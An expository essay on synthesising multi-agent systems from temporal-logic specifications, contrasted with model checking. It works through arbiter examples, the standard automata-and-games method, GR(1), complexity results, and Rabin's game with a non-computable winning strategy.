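# Synthesising multi-agent systems from specifications, and why a strategy must be constructed

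## Agents, strategies and temporal specifications

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents (programs, machines or people) that act in the same environment and each choose their own actions. Examples are robots that share a warehouse and circuits that share a bus on a chip. A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours of the system are acceptable. An engineer can build the system first and then check it against the specification. This check is called verification, or model checking when an algorithm does it for a system with finitely many states. Alternatively, the engineer can give the specification to an algorithm that either constructs a system satisfying it or reports that none exists. This is called synthesis. The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, and the first solutions came in the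 1960s.

An engineer can build a system and check it against a specification, or have the system constructed from the specification. Either way, somebody has to write the specification, which is useful in itself. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) lists among the benefits that it removes ambiguity from the requirements and reveals implicit assumptions about the participants. The choice between the two routes depends largely on what the engineer has at the end, and in particular on whether the agents can follow it. Making this precise requires a model of agents acting together, a language for what they should achieve, and a definition of a strategy.

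### Agents acting at the same time

The usual model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman define in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. It has five ingredients:

- a finite set of agents (or players);
- a set of states;
- for each agent and each state, a non-empty set of actions available to that agent there;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one action from every agent and returns exactly one next state;
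- a labelling, which lists the basic facts that are true in each state.

All agents choose at once, and only the combination of their choices determines what happens.

*Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) gives a small example. Two robots stand at a carriage on a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Each position of the carriage is a state, labelled with the fact pos0, pos1 or pos2. In every state, each robot can push or wait. Robot 1 pushes clockwise, so if it pushes alone the carriage moves from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 to 0. Robot 2 pushes the other way with equal force. If both push, or both wait, the carriage stays put.

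A history is a finite sequence of states that can occur, such as 0, 0, 1. A run is an infinite sequence of states. The labels along a run form a trace, an infinite record of what the agents could observe and what they did. The carriage's labels record only positions, but labels must also include actions when the specification depends on them. Traces are infinite because these systems, such as controllers and protocols, have no natural end at which they deliver a result.

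An agent's strategy is a rule that gives its next action for every history it may have seen. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, such as "wait at 0, push at 2, and wait at 1" for robot 1. Other strategies depend on the history, as in Jamroga's example, "push if the history has even length and ends at position 0, otherwise wait". A strategy profile for a group consists of one strategy for each member.

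Once a group has fixed its profile, the other agents can still act as they like, so many runs usually remain possible. These runs are the outcomes of the profile. For example, suppose robot 1 uses the memoryless strategy above and the carriage starts at 0. Robot 1 waits at 0, so the carriage stays there unless robot 2 pushes, which moves it to 2. Robot 1 pushes at 2, so the carriage either stays there or moves back to 0. The outcomes are therefore all the runs that start at 0 and visit only 0 and 2, so the carriage never reaches position 1, whatever robot 2 does.

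The set of possible traces doesn't determine what each agent in a system can enforce, so a description of the system must also include the agents' simultaneous choices. Alur and his co-authors give an example in which a process controls a variable x, which starts false and which the process may permanently set to true. The environment (everything that the process does not control) sets a second variable y at every step. In one version, the environment chooses y independently of what the process does to x in that step. In the other, y may depend on the new value of x. Both versions allow exactly the same traces, but the environment can guarantee that x and y are always equal only in the second, because in the first it would have to guess the new value of x.

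### Properties of a single trace

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for properties of traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying systems that run indefinitely. It adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", and four of them suffice here:

- X p ("next"): p is true at the next position of the trace.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later position.
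- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later position.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position before that.

Until is strong, meaning that p U q requires q to hold eventually. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates "not F not p". The operators can be nested, and their order matters. In the carriage example, G F pos0 means that the carriage is at position 0 infinitely often, while F G pos0 means that it eventually stays there forever. If robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits, the carriage circles forever, so the trace satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

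An LTL formula specifies which traces are acceptable. A system satisfies the formula if all of its traces do.

The standard small example in this literature is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource such as a communication bus. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify one for two clients. Client 1 raises a request signal r1 and waits for a grant signal g1, and client 2 does the same with r2 and g2. The clients control the requests and the arbiter controls the grants. The specification is the conjunction of three formulas:

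- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the arbiter never grants the resource to both clients at once (mutual exclusion).
- G (r1 → F g1): whenever client 1 requests, a grant to client 1 comes at that moment or later (response).
- G (r2 → F g2): the same for client 2.

Suppose both clients request at the first step, the arbiter grants client 1 at once and client 2 one step later, and nothing happens after that. This trace satisfies the formulas, and it still would if the second grant came a million steps later, because F sets no deadline. One grant also satisfies any number of earlier requests from the same client. An observer can identify the step at which the arbiter breaks mutual exclusion, but no finite part of the trace can prove that it neglects client 1, since the grant might still come. The formulas place no conditions on the clients, which may request constantly or never. They also don't require a request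 to precede a grant, so they allow arbiters that nobody intended.

### What a group can enforce

LTL describes one trace at a time, with "for all traces of the system" understood. It has no means of expressing that some agents are able to secure a result against others. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, adds this. For a group (or coalition) A and a temporal property φ, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that A can enforce φ, and its definition has two layers:

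⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true in a state q if A has a strategy profile for which every outcome from q satisfies φ.

In ATL proper, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ goes with a single temporal operator. The larger logic ATL\* allows any LTL formula after it, and the arbiter's response properties, as written, need this because they have an F inside a G. (Strategy Logic goes further still and quantifies over strategies as objects in their own right.)

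In the carriage example, ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ G ¬pos1 is true at position 0 because of the strategy already described. The formula ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ F pos1 is false there because robot 2 may push whenever robot 1 pushes and wait whenever robot 1 waits, in which case the carriage never moves. Together, the robots can move the carriage to any position.

The difference between "it could happen" and "this agent can make it happen" matters in practice. Alur and colleagues discuss a protocol that keeps the memory of a multiprocessor machine consistent. Its verifiers wanted to ensure that no processor is blocked forever from a memory cell. They used an older branching-time logic to require that every state have some continuation in which the processor reads and some continuation in which it writes. A system can meet that requirement even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. Replacing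 the two possibilities with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F write requires that processor a can get access whatever the other processors do, which is closer to what the verifiers meant.

What a group can enforce also depends on the actions available to everyone else. Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, give the example of a contract by which Anna and Brita swap two assets without trusting each other. The desired property is ⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩ G (both have deposited → F both have swapped). If the designers upgrade the contract so that either party may reject the swap, Anna keeps her goal and her old actions but loses this ability, because Brita can now reject. Statements that a group *cannot* enforce something are just as useful. Dima and Jamroga, for example, describe security roughly as the inability of unauthorised users to complete certain tasks.

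The arbiter can be modelled in the same way. Each state records which of the four signals are on, and the clients and the arbiter set their own signals freely at each step. The specification is realisable, meaning that some arbiter can meet it, exactly when ⟨⟨arbiter⟩⟩ φ is true, where φ is the conjunction of the three formulas.

It matters that φ is the whole conjunction. The arbiter can enforce mutual exclusion by never granting anything. It can enforce the response property for client 1 by granting client 1 at every step, and likewise for client 2. That gives three true statements of the form ⟨⟨arbiter⟩⟩, but the three strategies behind them are incompatible, and nobody could assemble an arbiter from them. (An arbiter that does all three things at once exists, but one has to find it separately.)

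### Four meanings of "constructive"

The rule "wait at 0, push at 2" is a witness for ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ G ¬pos1, an explicit object that shows an existence claim to be true and can itself be checked. In this subject the witness is usually a strategy or a program. We can often learn more from a witness than from the claim alone. In the arbiter example, the witness for ⟨⟨client 1⟩⟩ G (r1 → F g1) is the strategy of never requesting anything, so the truth of the formula doesn't mean that client 1 has a way of getting served.

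People who ask for a "constructive" answer to a question about strategies may want any of four things, which are not equivalent: that a strategy exists, that an algorithm outputs it, that the agents can execute it, or that the agents know it is the right one.

Jamroga notes that the definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ requires only that a strategy exist. Whether the formula holds is a yes-or-no question, and someone may prove that the answer is yes without producing a strategy.

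Constructing a strategy is a stronger demand than deciding whether one exists. Finkbeiner and Klein include both in the synthesis problem, which they define as determining whether the specification is realisable and, if it is, constructing a finite-state machine that satisfies it. For many games, the construction takes little work beyond the decision, but this need not be true in general. Galimullin and colleagues give an example from a related problem, that of finding a change to a model (such as a public announcement to the agents) rather than a strategy. An algorithm can establish that a suitable announcement exists by checking all the smaller models that could result from an announcement. This doesn't produce the announcement as a formula, and a formula written afterwards is usually exponentially long. They add that deciding whether a suitable change exists and constructing it may also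 differ in computational complexity.

Whether agents can execute a strategy depends on what they can observe. Jamroga remarks that concurrent game structures cannot represent uncertainty, so a strategy in them may prescribe different actions in any two states. Suppose now that robot 1 has a poor sensor and cannot tell position 0 from position 2. The formula ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ G ¬pos1 is still true in the model, with the rule "wait at 0, push at 2" as a correct witness, because the model leaves out the sensor's limits. But the robot can't follow that rule, and no other rule is sure to keep the carriage out of position 1, even if the robot knows that the carriage starts at 0. It must wait at the first step, because a push could take the carriage straight to 1. After that the carriage may be at 0 or at 2, and the robot has no action that is safe in both cases, since pushing is unsafe at 0 and waiting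 is unsafe at 2.

The remaining issue is what the agents know. Jamroga describes robots that must rescue people from a burning house, and lists three properties one might want: the robots can rescue everyone, they can and know that they can, and they can and know how to do it. The last two differ if, for example, one person is in one of two rooms and the robots have time to search only one. Either "go left" or "go right" will succeed, depending on where the person is. The robots can carry out either plan and know that one of them will work, but they do not know which.

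A group can have the same problem even when every member sees everything. Suppose the two robots at the carriage jointly aim to visit all three positions. The profile "robot 1 always pushes, robot 2 always waits" achieves this, as does the profile with the roles swapped. But if robot 1 follows the first profile and robot 2 the second, both push and the carriage never moves. A proof that the pair can succeed does not prevent this, but an algorithm that outputs one profile and gives each robot its own half does.

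## Checking a system that exists and constructing one that does not

Verification checks whether every trace of a given system M satisfies a formula φ. Synthesis starts with only φ and a division of the signals into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. In a system with several agents, the outputs include all of the agents' actions. We assume for now that a single controller sees every input and chooses every output.

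To make the synthesis question exact, write x₀, x₁, x₂, ... for the inputs at successive steps. A strategy σ gives an output for every finite sequence of inputs received so far. By the usual definition, which appears for example in *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023), φ is realisable if there is a strategy σ such that, for every infinite sequence of inputs, the trace

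(x₀, σ(x₀)), (x₁, σ(x₀x₁)), (x₂, σ(x₀x₁x₂)), ...

satisfies φ. Verification has the single quantifier "for all traces". Synthesis puts "there is a strategy" in front of it, and once somebody has fixed the strategy, what remains is a verification question.

Because of the extra quantifier, synthesis can't be split up by requirement the way verification can. A system satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂ exactly when it satisfies φ₁ and satisfies φ₂, so an engineer can verify a long list of requirements one at a time. In synthesis, the strategies that meet the separate requirements may be incompatible, as with the arbiter that never grants anything and the arbiter that always grants client 1. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, compares the problem to computing square roots. The relation x = y² is a good specification, and anybody can check a proposed y by squaring it, but the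 relation doesn't give a method for finding y.

A checking procedure gives a crude way of constructing systems. Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, point out that one can list all finite-state machines and check each in turn against the specification. This search will find a machine that works if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. A complete synthesis algorithm also needs a way to establish that no machine works.

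### Searching for a counterexample

A model checker searches for a trace of M that violates φ, and so satisfies ¬φ. It translates ¬φ into an automaton on infinite words, a finite-state machine that reads a trace one position at a time and moves between states as it reads. The simplest useful kind is a Büchi automaton, which has some states marked as accepting and accepts a trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Each state records what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

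The model checker then runs M and the automaton side by side, tracking pairs made up of one state from each. M violates φ exactly when some infinite path through these pairs visits accepting states infinitely often. Because there are finitely many pairs, such a path exists exactly when an accepting pair that lies on a cycle is reachable. The checker can therefore describe a counterexample finitely, as an initial stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever.

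An arbiter that grants client 1 whenever client 1 requests, and grants client 2 only when client 1 does not, satisfies mutual exclusion and the response property for client 1. When checking G (r2 → F g2), the model checker finds a one-step loop in which both clients request and client 1 gets the grant. The loop describes the whole infinite trace, so it proves that client 2 never gets a grant on that trace, which a finite part of the trace could not prove.

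Finkbeiner notes that model checking for LTL is in PSPACE, which means that it needs at most polynomial memory in the size of the input. The standard algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of states of M and exponentially with the length of φ. Formulas tend to be short, so the size of M is usually the greater difficulty.

### Satisfiable but not realisable

A formula is satisfiable if some trace satisfies it. An arbiter for one client, with request r and grant g, might have the specification

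G (g ↔ X r),

which requires a grant now exactly when a request comes at the next step. Pnueli uses this example and comments that it calls for clairvoyance. It separates three questions that are easy to run together:

| Question about G (g ↔ X r) | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does some trace satisfy it? (satisfiability) | Yes, for example the trace with no requests and no grants |
| Does every sequence of requests have a matching sequence of grants? | Yes, the same sequence moved one step earlier |
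| Is there one strategy that produces matching grants for every sequence of requests? (realisability) | No |

The last two rows contain the same quantifiers in a different order. Büchi and Landweber observe that a positive answer to the middle question would be enough if a system could see the entire infinite input before producing any output. But a real system has to commit to each output based only on the inputs so far.

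To prove that no system can do this, we only need to describe how the environment defeats every one. The environment can do anything at the first step. At each later step, it does the opposite of what the last grant signal requires, requesting if there was no grant and staying silent if there was one. Every system therefore violates the formula at the first step, although the violation only becomes visible at the second. This rule is a counterstrategy, and it needs only one bit of memory. It refutes all systems at once, including any that could compute what no computer can, whereas a counterexample trace refutes only one.

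In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper examine a requirement weaker than realisability, under which the implementor knows in advance exactly how the environment will react and needs an acceptable behaviour only for that environment. For a large class of specifications, including everything expressible in LTL, this requirement is equivalent to realisability, provided that the implementor can be asked to deal with any deterministic environment. In the case of the clairvoyant arbiter, the counterstrategy is itself a deterministic environment, and an implementor who knows that it is in use still has no acceptable grant to give. Engineers often know what the environment is like, and this knowledge helps if it restricts which environments can occur, but the restriction has to go into the specification.

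Unrealisable specifications are easy to write by accident. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* gives the example of a coffee machine that must brew for the next two cycles after somebody presses the start button, and must stop immediately and permanently after somebody presses the power-off button. Each requirement sounds reasonable, but the machine cannot meet both if a user presses start and then power-off one cycle later. Abadi and his co-authors call a specification "useless if it cannot be realized by any concrete implementation", and attribute errors of this sort to specifying what happens in "part of the universe outside the implementor's control".

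Researchers once overlooked this distinction. Pnueli recounts that the first work on synthesis from temporal logic, in the early 1980s, treated a specification as realisable whenever it was satisfiable and extracted a program from a satisfying model. For the arbiter, this method produced programs that work only if the clients cooperate fully.

### From Church's problem to a game

Church posed his problem for specifications in the monadic second-order logic of one successor (S1S), which was used in this field before temporal logic. S1S formulas refer directly to points in time and sets of such points. The temporal formula G (r1 → F g1) is written in S1S as a statement that for every time x at which r1 holds, there is a time y ≥ x at which g1 holds. Robert McNaughton proposed treating the problem as an infinite game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment chooses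 the inputs, then the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification.

Büchi and Landweber (1969) solved the problem by proving that in every game of this kind, one of the two players has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. The crude search can therefore be extended so that it always stops. It lists the finite-state systems and the finite-state strategies of the environment in parallel, and checks each one until it finds either an implementation or a counterstrategy. Their own algorithm is more direct, but it depends on the same fact. When a specification is unrealisable, a complete synthesis tool can also return a counterstrategy that an engineer can run and examine.

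Michael Rabin found a different solution at about the same time. He represented an implementation as an infinite tree that branches on the possible inputs at each step and has the system's output at each node. He then built an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that satisfy the specification, so synthesis means finding a tree it accepts. An algorithm again does this by solving a game, but Finkbeiner points out that going through automata is useful because it lets one manipulate whole sets of implementations.

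These solutions established that an algorithm exists, but it can require an impractical amount of computation. Translating an S1S formula can produce an automaton whose size is a tower of exponentials, with a height that grows with the formula. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) returned to the problem, using LTL as the specification language and allowing the environment to act as an adversary. The method that came out of this work is still standard, and the two-client arbiter can illustrate each of its steps.

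### From the formula to a machine

The first step translates the formula into an automaton. For G (r1 → F g1), two states are enough, "idle" and "owed". The automaton starts in idle and moves to owed when client 1 makes a request and gets no grant in the same step. It returns to idle when client 1 gets a grant. The trace satisfies the response property exactly when the automaton is in idle infinitely often. An identical automaton tracks client 2. Mutual exclusion requires only one more state, "failed", which the automaton enters if both grants are ever on together and then never leaves.

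Running the two response automata together gives four combinations (nobody owed, client 1 owed, client 2 owed, both owed) and two conditions, because each client must be idle infinitely often. A turn marker reduces the two conditions to one. While the marker is at 1, the automaton waits for client 1 to be idle, then moves the marker to 2, where it waits for client 2 to be idle before moving the marker back. The automaton accepts a trace exactly when the marker goes round infinitely often. The result has eight states, four for each position of the marker, plus the failed state.

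This automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the current signals always fix its next state. Automata that come from LTL formulas are generally nondeterministic and may have to guess how the trace will continue. Guessing does no harm in model checking, where the whole trace is available and one good guess suffices. In a game, it can make the system lose, as Jacobs (2013) illustrates with another coffee machine. The machine may never pour without water, and if water arrives infinitely often, it must eventually serve everybody who presses the button. A machine that pours whenever there is water satisfies this specification. But the nondeterministic automaton must at some point guess whether the water has stopped for good. If it guesses that the water has stopped, the environment sends more. If it never guesses this, the environment cuts off the water with a customer still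 waiting. So the system loses the game played on this automaton, even though the specification is realisable.

The second step is therefore determinisation, which replaces the automaton with an equivalent deterministic one. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL property, so the new automaton needs a richer acceptance condition. A common choice is the parity condition, which assigns a number to each state and accepts a run if the least number that occurs infinitely often is even. McNaughton proved in 1966 that determinisation is always possible, and in 1988 Shmuel Safra gave a construction that produces much smaller automata.

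The third step turns the deterministic automaton into a game. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes this as splitting every state according to inputs and outputs. The automaton reads a set of requests and grants in one step. In the game, the environment picks the requests, then the system picks the grants, and the play continues from the automaton's next state. Either order of moves works for the arbiter, but the order matters for some specifications. For example, a system can satisfy G (g ↔ r) only if it sees the current request before it acts.

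The fourth step solves the game. The basic operation takes a set S of positions and computes the positions from which the system can force the play into S in one round, whatever the environment does. An algorithm repeats this until the set stops changing. In the arbiter game, it first discards the failed state. It would also discard any position from which the environment could force a visit to that state, but there are none, because the system can always avoid granting both clients. It then finds the positions from which the system can force the turn marker to move. When the marker is at 1, a grant to client 1 makes client 1 idle at once, and the marker moves to 2. When the marker is at 2, a grant to client 2 moves it back. The system can therefore keep the marker moving forever from each of the eight remaining states, so it wins the game.

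The last step reads an implementation off the winning strategy. In a parity game the winner always has a memoryless strategy, so the states of the automaton can serve directly as the states of the machine. Here the strategy "grant the client at the marker" ignores which clients are owed. The four states for each position of the marker therefore behave alike, and merging them leaves a machine with two states:

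| State | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | grant client 1 only | B, whatever the requests |
| B | grant client 2 only | A, whatever the requests |

Anyone can verify the result by hand. Exactly one grant is on at every step, which gives mutual exclusion. Each client gets a grant at every second step, so no request waits more than one step. A smaller machine would not meet the specification. If both clients request at every step, a machine with one state gives the same answer each time, so at least one client waits forever.

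The arbiter grants the resource to clients that never asked for it, which the specification allows. Finkbeiner shows another correct arbiter, with five states, that keeps track of the requests, and he describes blind alternation as the much simpler solution. The formula gives no reason to prefer either. The game-based method may return a larger machine than necessary, which is why Finkbeiner and Klein contrast it with algorithms that aim for small implementations. Bounded synthesis, for example, fixes the number of states in advance and searches only for machines of that size. It would fail to find an arbiter with one state and succeed with two.

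### Where the cost arises

The arbiter did not need the most computationally demanding parts of the method. In general, a formula of length n can require a Büchi automaton with exponentially many states in n, because the automaton must distinguish different sets of subformulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. Determinisation can add a second exponential, because the deterministic automaton has to follow all the runs of the original one at once. Safra's construction turns N states into as many as 2^O(N log N). If we ignore the constants and take n = 10, the Büchi automaton may have about a thousand states, and the number of states in the deterministic one may be about three thousand digits long. Solving the game does not add a further exponential, so the whole method takes doubly exponential time.

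Deciding whether an LTL specification is realisable is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. This means that it is as hard as any problem in the class, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Reactive Synthesis: Branching Logics and Parameterized Systems* (2018) outlines the proof. Given a Turing machine that uses exponential space and alternates between two kinds of choice, one can write an LTL specification that is realisable exactly when the machine accepts its input. Deciding whether such a machine accepts is already known to be 2EXPTIME-complete, so deciding realisability must be at least as hard.

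Synthesis is therefore provably harder than model checking. Every problem in PSPACE has an algorithm that runs in singly exponential time, and the time hierarchy theorem implies that 2EXPTIME-complete problems have no such algorithm. However, this comparison slightly understates the work needed to get a correct system through model checking, because the model checker receives M as part of its input, and its bound excludes the work of designing M and repairing it after each counterexample.

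Other agents in the environment need not make the bound worse. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, construct a strategy for one agent that ascribes an LTL goal to each of its peers and assumes that each peer follows some strategy that enforces its goal. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete. (The construction of separate programs for agents with different information is another matter, and is undecidable in general.)

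According to Pnueli, the 1989 result "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time". In hindsight that reaction looks excessive, because a worst-case bound holds for the hardest formulas of each length, and the specifications engineers write have a good deal of structure.

### A fragment that avoids both exponentials

The most successful use of that structure starts from the observation that specifications usually contain assumptions about the environment as well as guarantees by the system. Pnueli gives the example of an arbiter that needs an assumption about its environment. Each client keeps its request signal on while it uses the resource, and turns the signal off to release the resource. The arbiter must never grant two clients at once or withdraw a client's grant while that client's request is on, and each client's grant signal must agree with its request signal infinitely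 often.

This specification is unrealisable because the clients have a counterstrategy in which both request the resource and never release it. If the arbiter grants client 1, it can never withdraw the grant, so it can never serve client 2, and vice versa. If it grants neither, it fails both. The remedy is to assume that a client which has the resource eventually releases it. For client 1, this assumption is G F ¬(r1 ∧ g1). The arbiter then has to meet its guarantees only if both clients satisfy their assumptions.

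Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study specifications with exactly this form, which they call General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). At its core is the implication

(G F p₁ ∧ ... ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ ... ∧ G F qₙ),

where each p and q is a condition on a single step, without temporal operators. Rules for how each side may start and how it may move from one step to the next accompany the implication. If the conditions p₁ to pₘ each hold infinitely often, then so must q₁ to qₙ.

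Response properties such as G (r1 → F g1) don't have this form, because an F appears inside an implication. The user can rewrite them in this form by adding a variable that records whether client 1 is owed a grant, with rules for updating it, and then requiring G F ¬owed1. The variable and its rules are the two-state automaton from before, written by hand. Since the user supplies deterministic automata of this kind in place of arbitrary formulas, the algorithm can skip translation and determinisation, the two exponential steps.

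The algorithm solves the remaining game in O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where N is the number of states of the design and each step operates on a whole set of states at once. N can be exponential in the number of variables, so the number of steps is still exponential in the size of the specification, but only singly exponential. Restricting specifications to GR(1) loses some expressive power. In particular, GR(1) cannot express several separate conditions of the form "if this client asks infinitely often, it gets served infinitely often" when each has its own premise. Bloem and colleagues argue that this restriction affects few practical specifications.

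For each guarantee qⱼ, the algorithm computes a memoryless strategy that either leads the play to a state where qⱼ holds or keeps it forever in states where one of the assumptions fails. The implementation uses a counter to track the current guarantee, and moves to the next one when that guarantee holds. The turn marker in the two-client arbiter is this counter.

Their main test was the arbiter for the AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for communication between components on a chip. Synthesising an arbiter took a few seconds for two masters (the components that request the bus), about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Constructing the strategy took most of this time, and deciding that the specification was realisable took only a small fraction. The arbiter serves the masters in rotation, as one would expect from the counter. For one master, the synthesised circuit was about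 the same size as a handwritten one. But the handwritten design hardly grew as masters were added, and at ten masters the synthesised circuit was about a hundred times larger.

The experiment shows that GR(1) synthesis can handle a real design of modest size. It also shows that the algorithm does not reuse the idea behind a two-master design for twelve masters, as a human designer would, but solves each case as a new and larger game.

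### What each approach offers

Synthesis can determine whether any system could meet the requirements, which verification cannot. Suppose an engineer designs an arbiter for Pnueli's clients without assuming that they release the resource. A model checker will find a counterexample to the design and another after each repair, but these counterexamples don't show that every possible repair will fail. A synthesis tool detects that no design can work before anyone has designed anything, and the counterstrategy points to the missing assumption. Pnueli recommends synthesis for this purpose even when engineers will write the final design themselves. Bloem and colleagues doubt that they would have arrived at a complete and consistent AMBA specification without it.

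Synthesis also lets designers maintain the specification instead of the implementation. To change the AMBA arbiter's behaviour, they edit a formula and rerun the algorithm. The specification was short and easy to change, and help-desk staff at ARM, the company behind the standard, quickly found errors in an early version.

That works only for systems that somebody is about to build, and most systems that need checking exist already. The owner of a controller that has run for ten years wants to know whether it has a particular fault, and building a new controller with different behaviour would not tell them. Verification can also check one requirement at a time, such as that two valves never open together, without a specification of everything else the controller does. Synthesis from that requirement alone could produce a controller that meets it by never opening a valve.

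Designers often have an agent learn its behaviour from data because they cannot write down everything it should do. Like legacy code, such an agent has no full specification to synthesise from. Its designers may still be able to state a few properties that it must never violate. If the agent, or a faithful model of it, has finitely many states, a model checker can decide whether it has those properties, however its behaviour came about. The same applies to designs proposed by a language model. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses a model checker to prove such a design correct or return a counterexample for repair.

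Handwritten designs also have the advantage of being easier to read. Bloem and colleagues describe their tool's output as a complicated network of gates that would be hard to modify by hand. This matters less if engineers make every future change through the specification, but much more if they must quickly find out why a chip has stopped responding. A handwritten arbiter that has passed a model checker satisfies its specification, and engineers can also inspect how it works.

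Finally, a synthesis tool can produce a machine that violates the specification, even though its output is called "correct by construction". The theorem behind that phrase is about the algorithm, while the tool is a large program whose translations and optimisations may contain mistakes. A separately written model checker can check the machine against the formula without relying on how the synthesis tool found its answer. If the tool reports that the specification is unrealisable, the model checker can take the counterstrategy in place of the system and confirm that every trace it allows violates the specification.

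## Knowing that a strategy exists and having one

For a finite-state game, the algorithm that decides whether the system can win also produces a strategy. In general, though, a proof that a winning strategy exists need not provide one. In the board game Hex, a short proof shows that the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for the standard board. In a game that Michael Rabin described in 1957, one player has a winning strategy that no computer program can carry out.

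### A winning strategy that no program can compute

Rabin's game lasts three moves. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, gives the rules:

1. Player 1 names a natural number i.
2. Player 2, who knows i, names a number j.
3. Player 1, who knows both, names a number k.

Both players also know a computable function g. Player 1 wins if g(k) = i + j; otherwise, player 2 wins.

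Let S be the set of all values of g. If i + j is in S, player 1 can compute g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on until the sum appears, and then name the k that produced it. If i + j is not in S, no k wins, so player 2 has to keep the sum out of S. Player 2 has a winning strategy as long as infinitely many numbers lie outside S, because for every i some number t outside S is larger than i, and the reply j = t − i wins.

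Rabin chose S so that no program can find these replies. His S is a simple set, which means that a program can list its members, infinitely many numbers lie outside it, and no program can list infinitely many numbers that all lie outside it. Emil Post had constructed such a set in 1944. His construction assigns the labels 0, 1, 2, ... to the programs that print natural numbers and runs them all side by side. For each e, it puts into S the first number greater than 2e that program e prints, if it ever prints one.

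A program can carry out this procedure and so list S. Any program that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one that goes into S, so no program can list infinitely many numbers outside S. Yet infinitely many numbers are outside S. A number no greater than 2n can enter S only through one of the programs 0 to n − 1, and each program contributes at most one number. So at most n of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n are in S, and at least n + 1 are outside, for every n.

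*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) proves in a few lines that player 2 has no computable winning strategy. Suppose a program computes a winning reply f(i) to every opening i. Another program could then print i + f(i) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sums all lie outside S because f wins, and infinitely many of them are different because i + f(i) is at least i. The second program would therefore list infinitely many numbers outside S, which is impossible.

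With Post's set, player 2 can narrow the search for a winning reply down to a short list. At most i + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2i + 2 are in S, so at least i + 2 are outside it. Only i + 1 of the numbers are less than or equal to i, so at least one number from i + 1 to 2i + 2 is outside S. At least one of the replies 1, 2, ..., i + 2 therefore wins. If player 1 opens with 3, for example, player 2 knows that at least one of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 wins, but has no general way to recognise which. The sum for a losing reply eventually appears in the list of S, but the sum for a winning reply never does, and no general method can tell player 2 when to stop waiting.

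Player 2 can still use a program that wins most of the time, but Suppes reports Rabin's further result that if player 2 always uses the same computable strategy, player 1 can discover how to beat it after finitely many games. Player 1 could do this by opening with 0, 1, 2 and so on, writing down the resulting sums, and computing more values of g between games. Some sum must lie in S, so a computed value eventually matches a recorded sum, and player 1 can repeat the winning moves from then on.

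Conversely, deciding whether a winning strategy exists can be harder than finding one when it does. In another of Poonen's examples, a single player names a number and wins if a given program halts within that many steps. If a winning number exists, the player can find it by running the program and counting the steps until it halts. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether a winning number exists, because that is the halting problem.

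Rabin's game needs infinitely many positions but not unusual rules. Poonen mentions that J. P. Jones proved the same results with games in which the players choose numbers and the value of a polynomial at those numbers determines the winner. Models of agents with unbounded counters or message queues also have infinitely many positions. For such a model, a proof that the agents have a winning strategy doesn't by itself imply that any program could carry one out.

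### Determinacy

A game is determined if one of its players has a winning strategy. Every game with a fixed finite number of moves, perfect information and no draws is determined. Poonen credits this result to László Kalmár, who built on work by Ernst Zermelo and Dénes König. The result applies to Rabin's game, so one of its players must have a winning strategy.

Infinite games need a separate argument. *Gale-Stewart Games* (Soare, 2016) begins with the theorem that David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 for games with an open winning condition, which means that whenever player 1 wins, some finite part of the play already secures the win. Suppose player 1 has no winning strategy at the start. Then no move by player 1 can create one, and player 2 always has a reply that leaves player 1 without one. If player 2 always chooses such a reply, player 1 never secures a win at any finite stage,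 so player 2 wins.

This proof describes a strategy for player 2, which is to stay in positions from which player 1 has no winning strategy, but it gives no method for recognising those positions. In Rabin's game, this strategy amounts to "keep the sum out of S".

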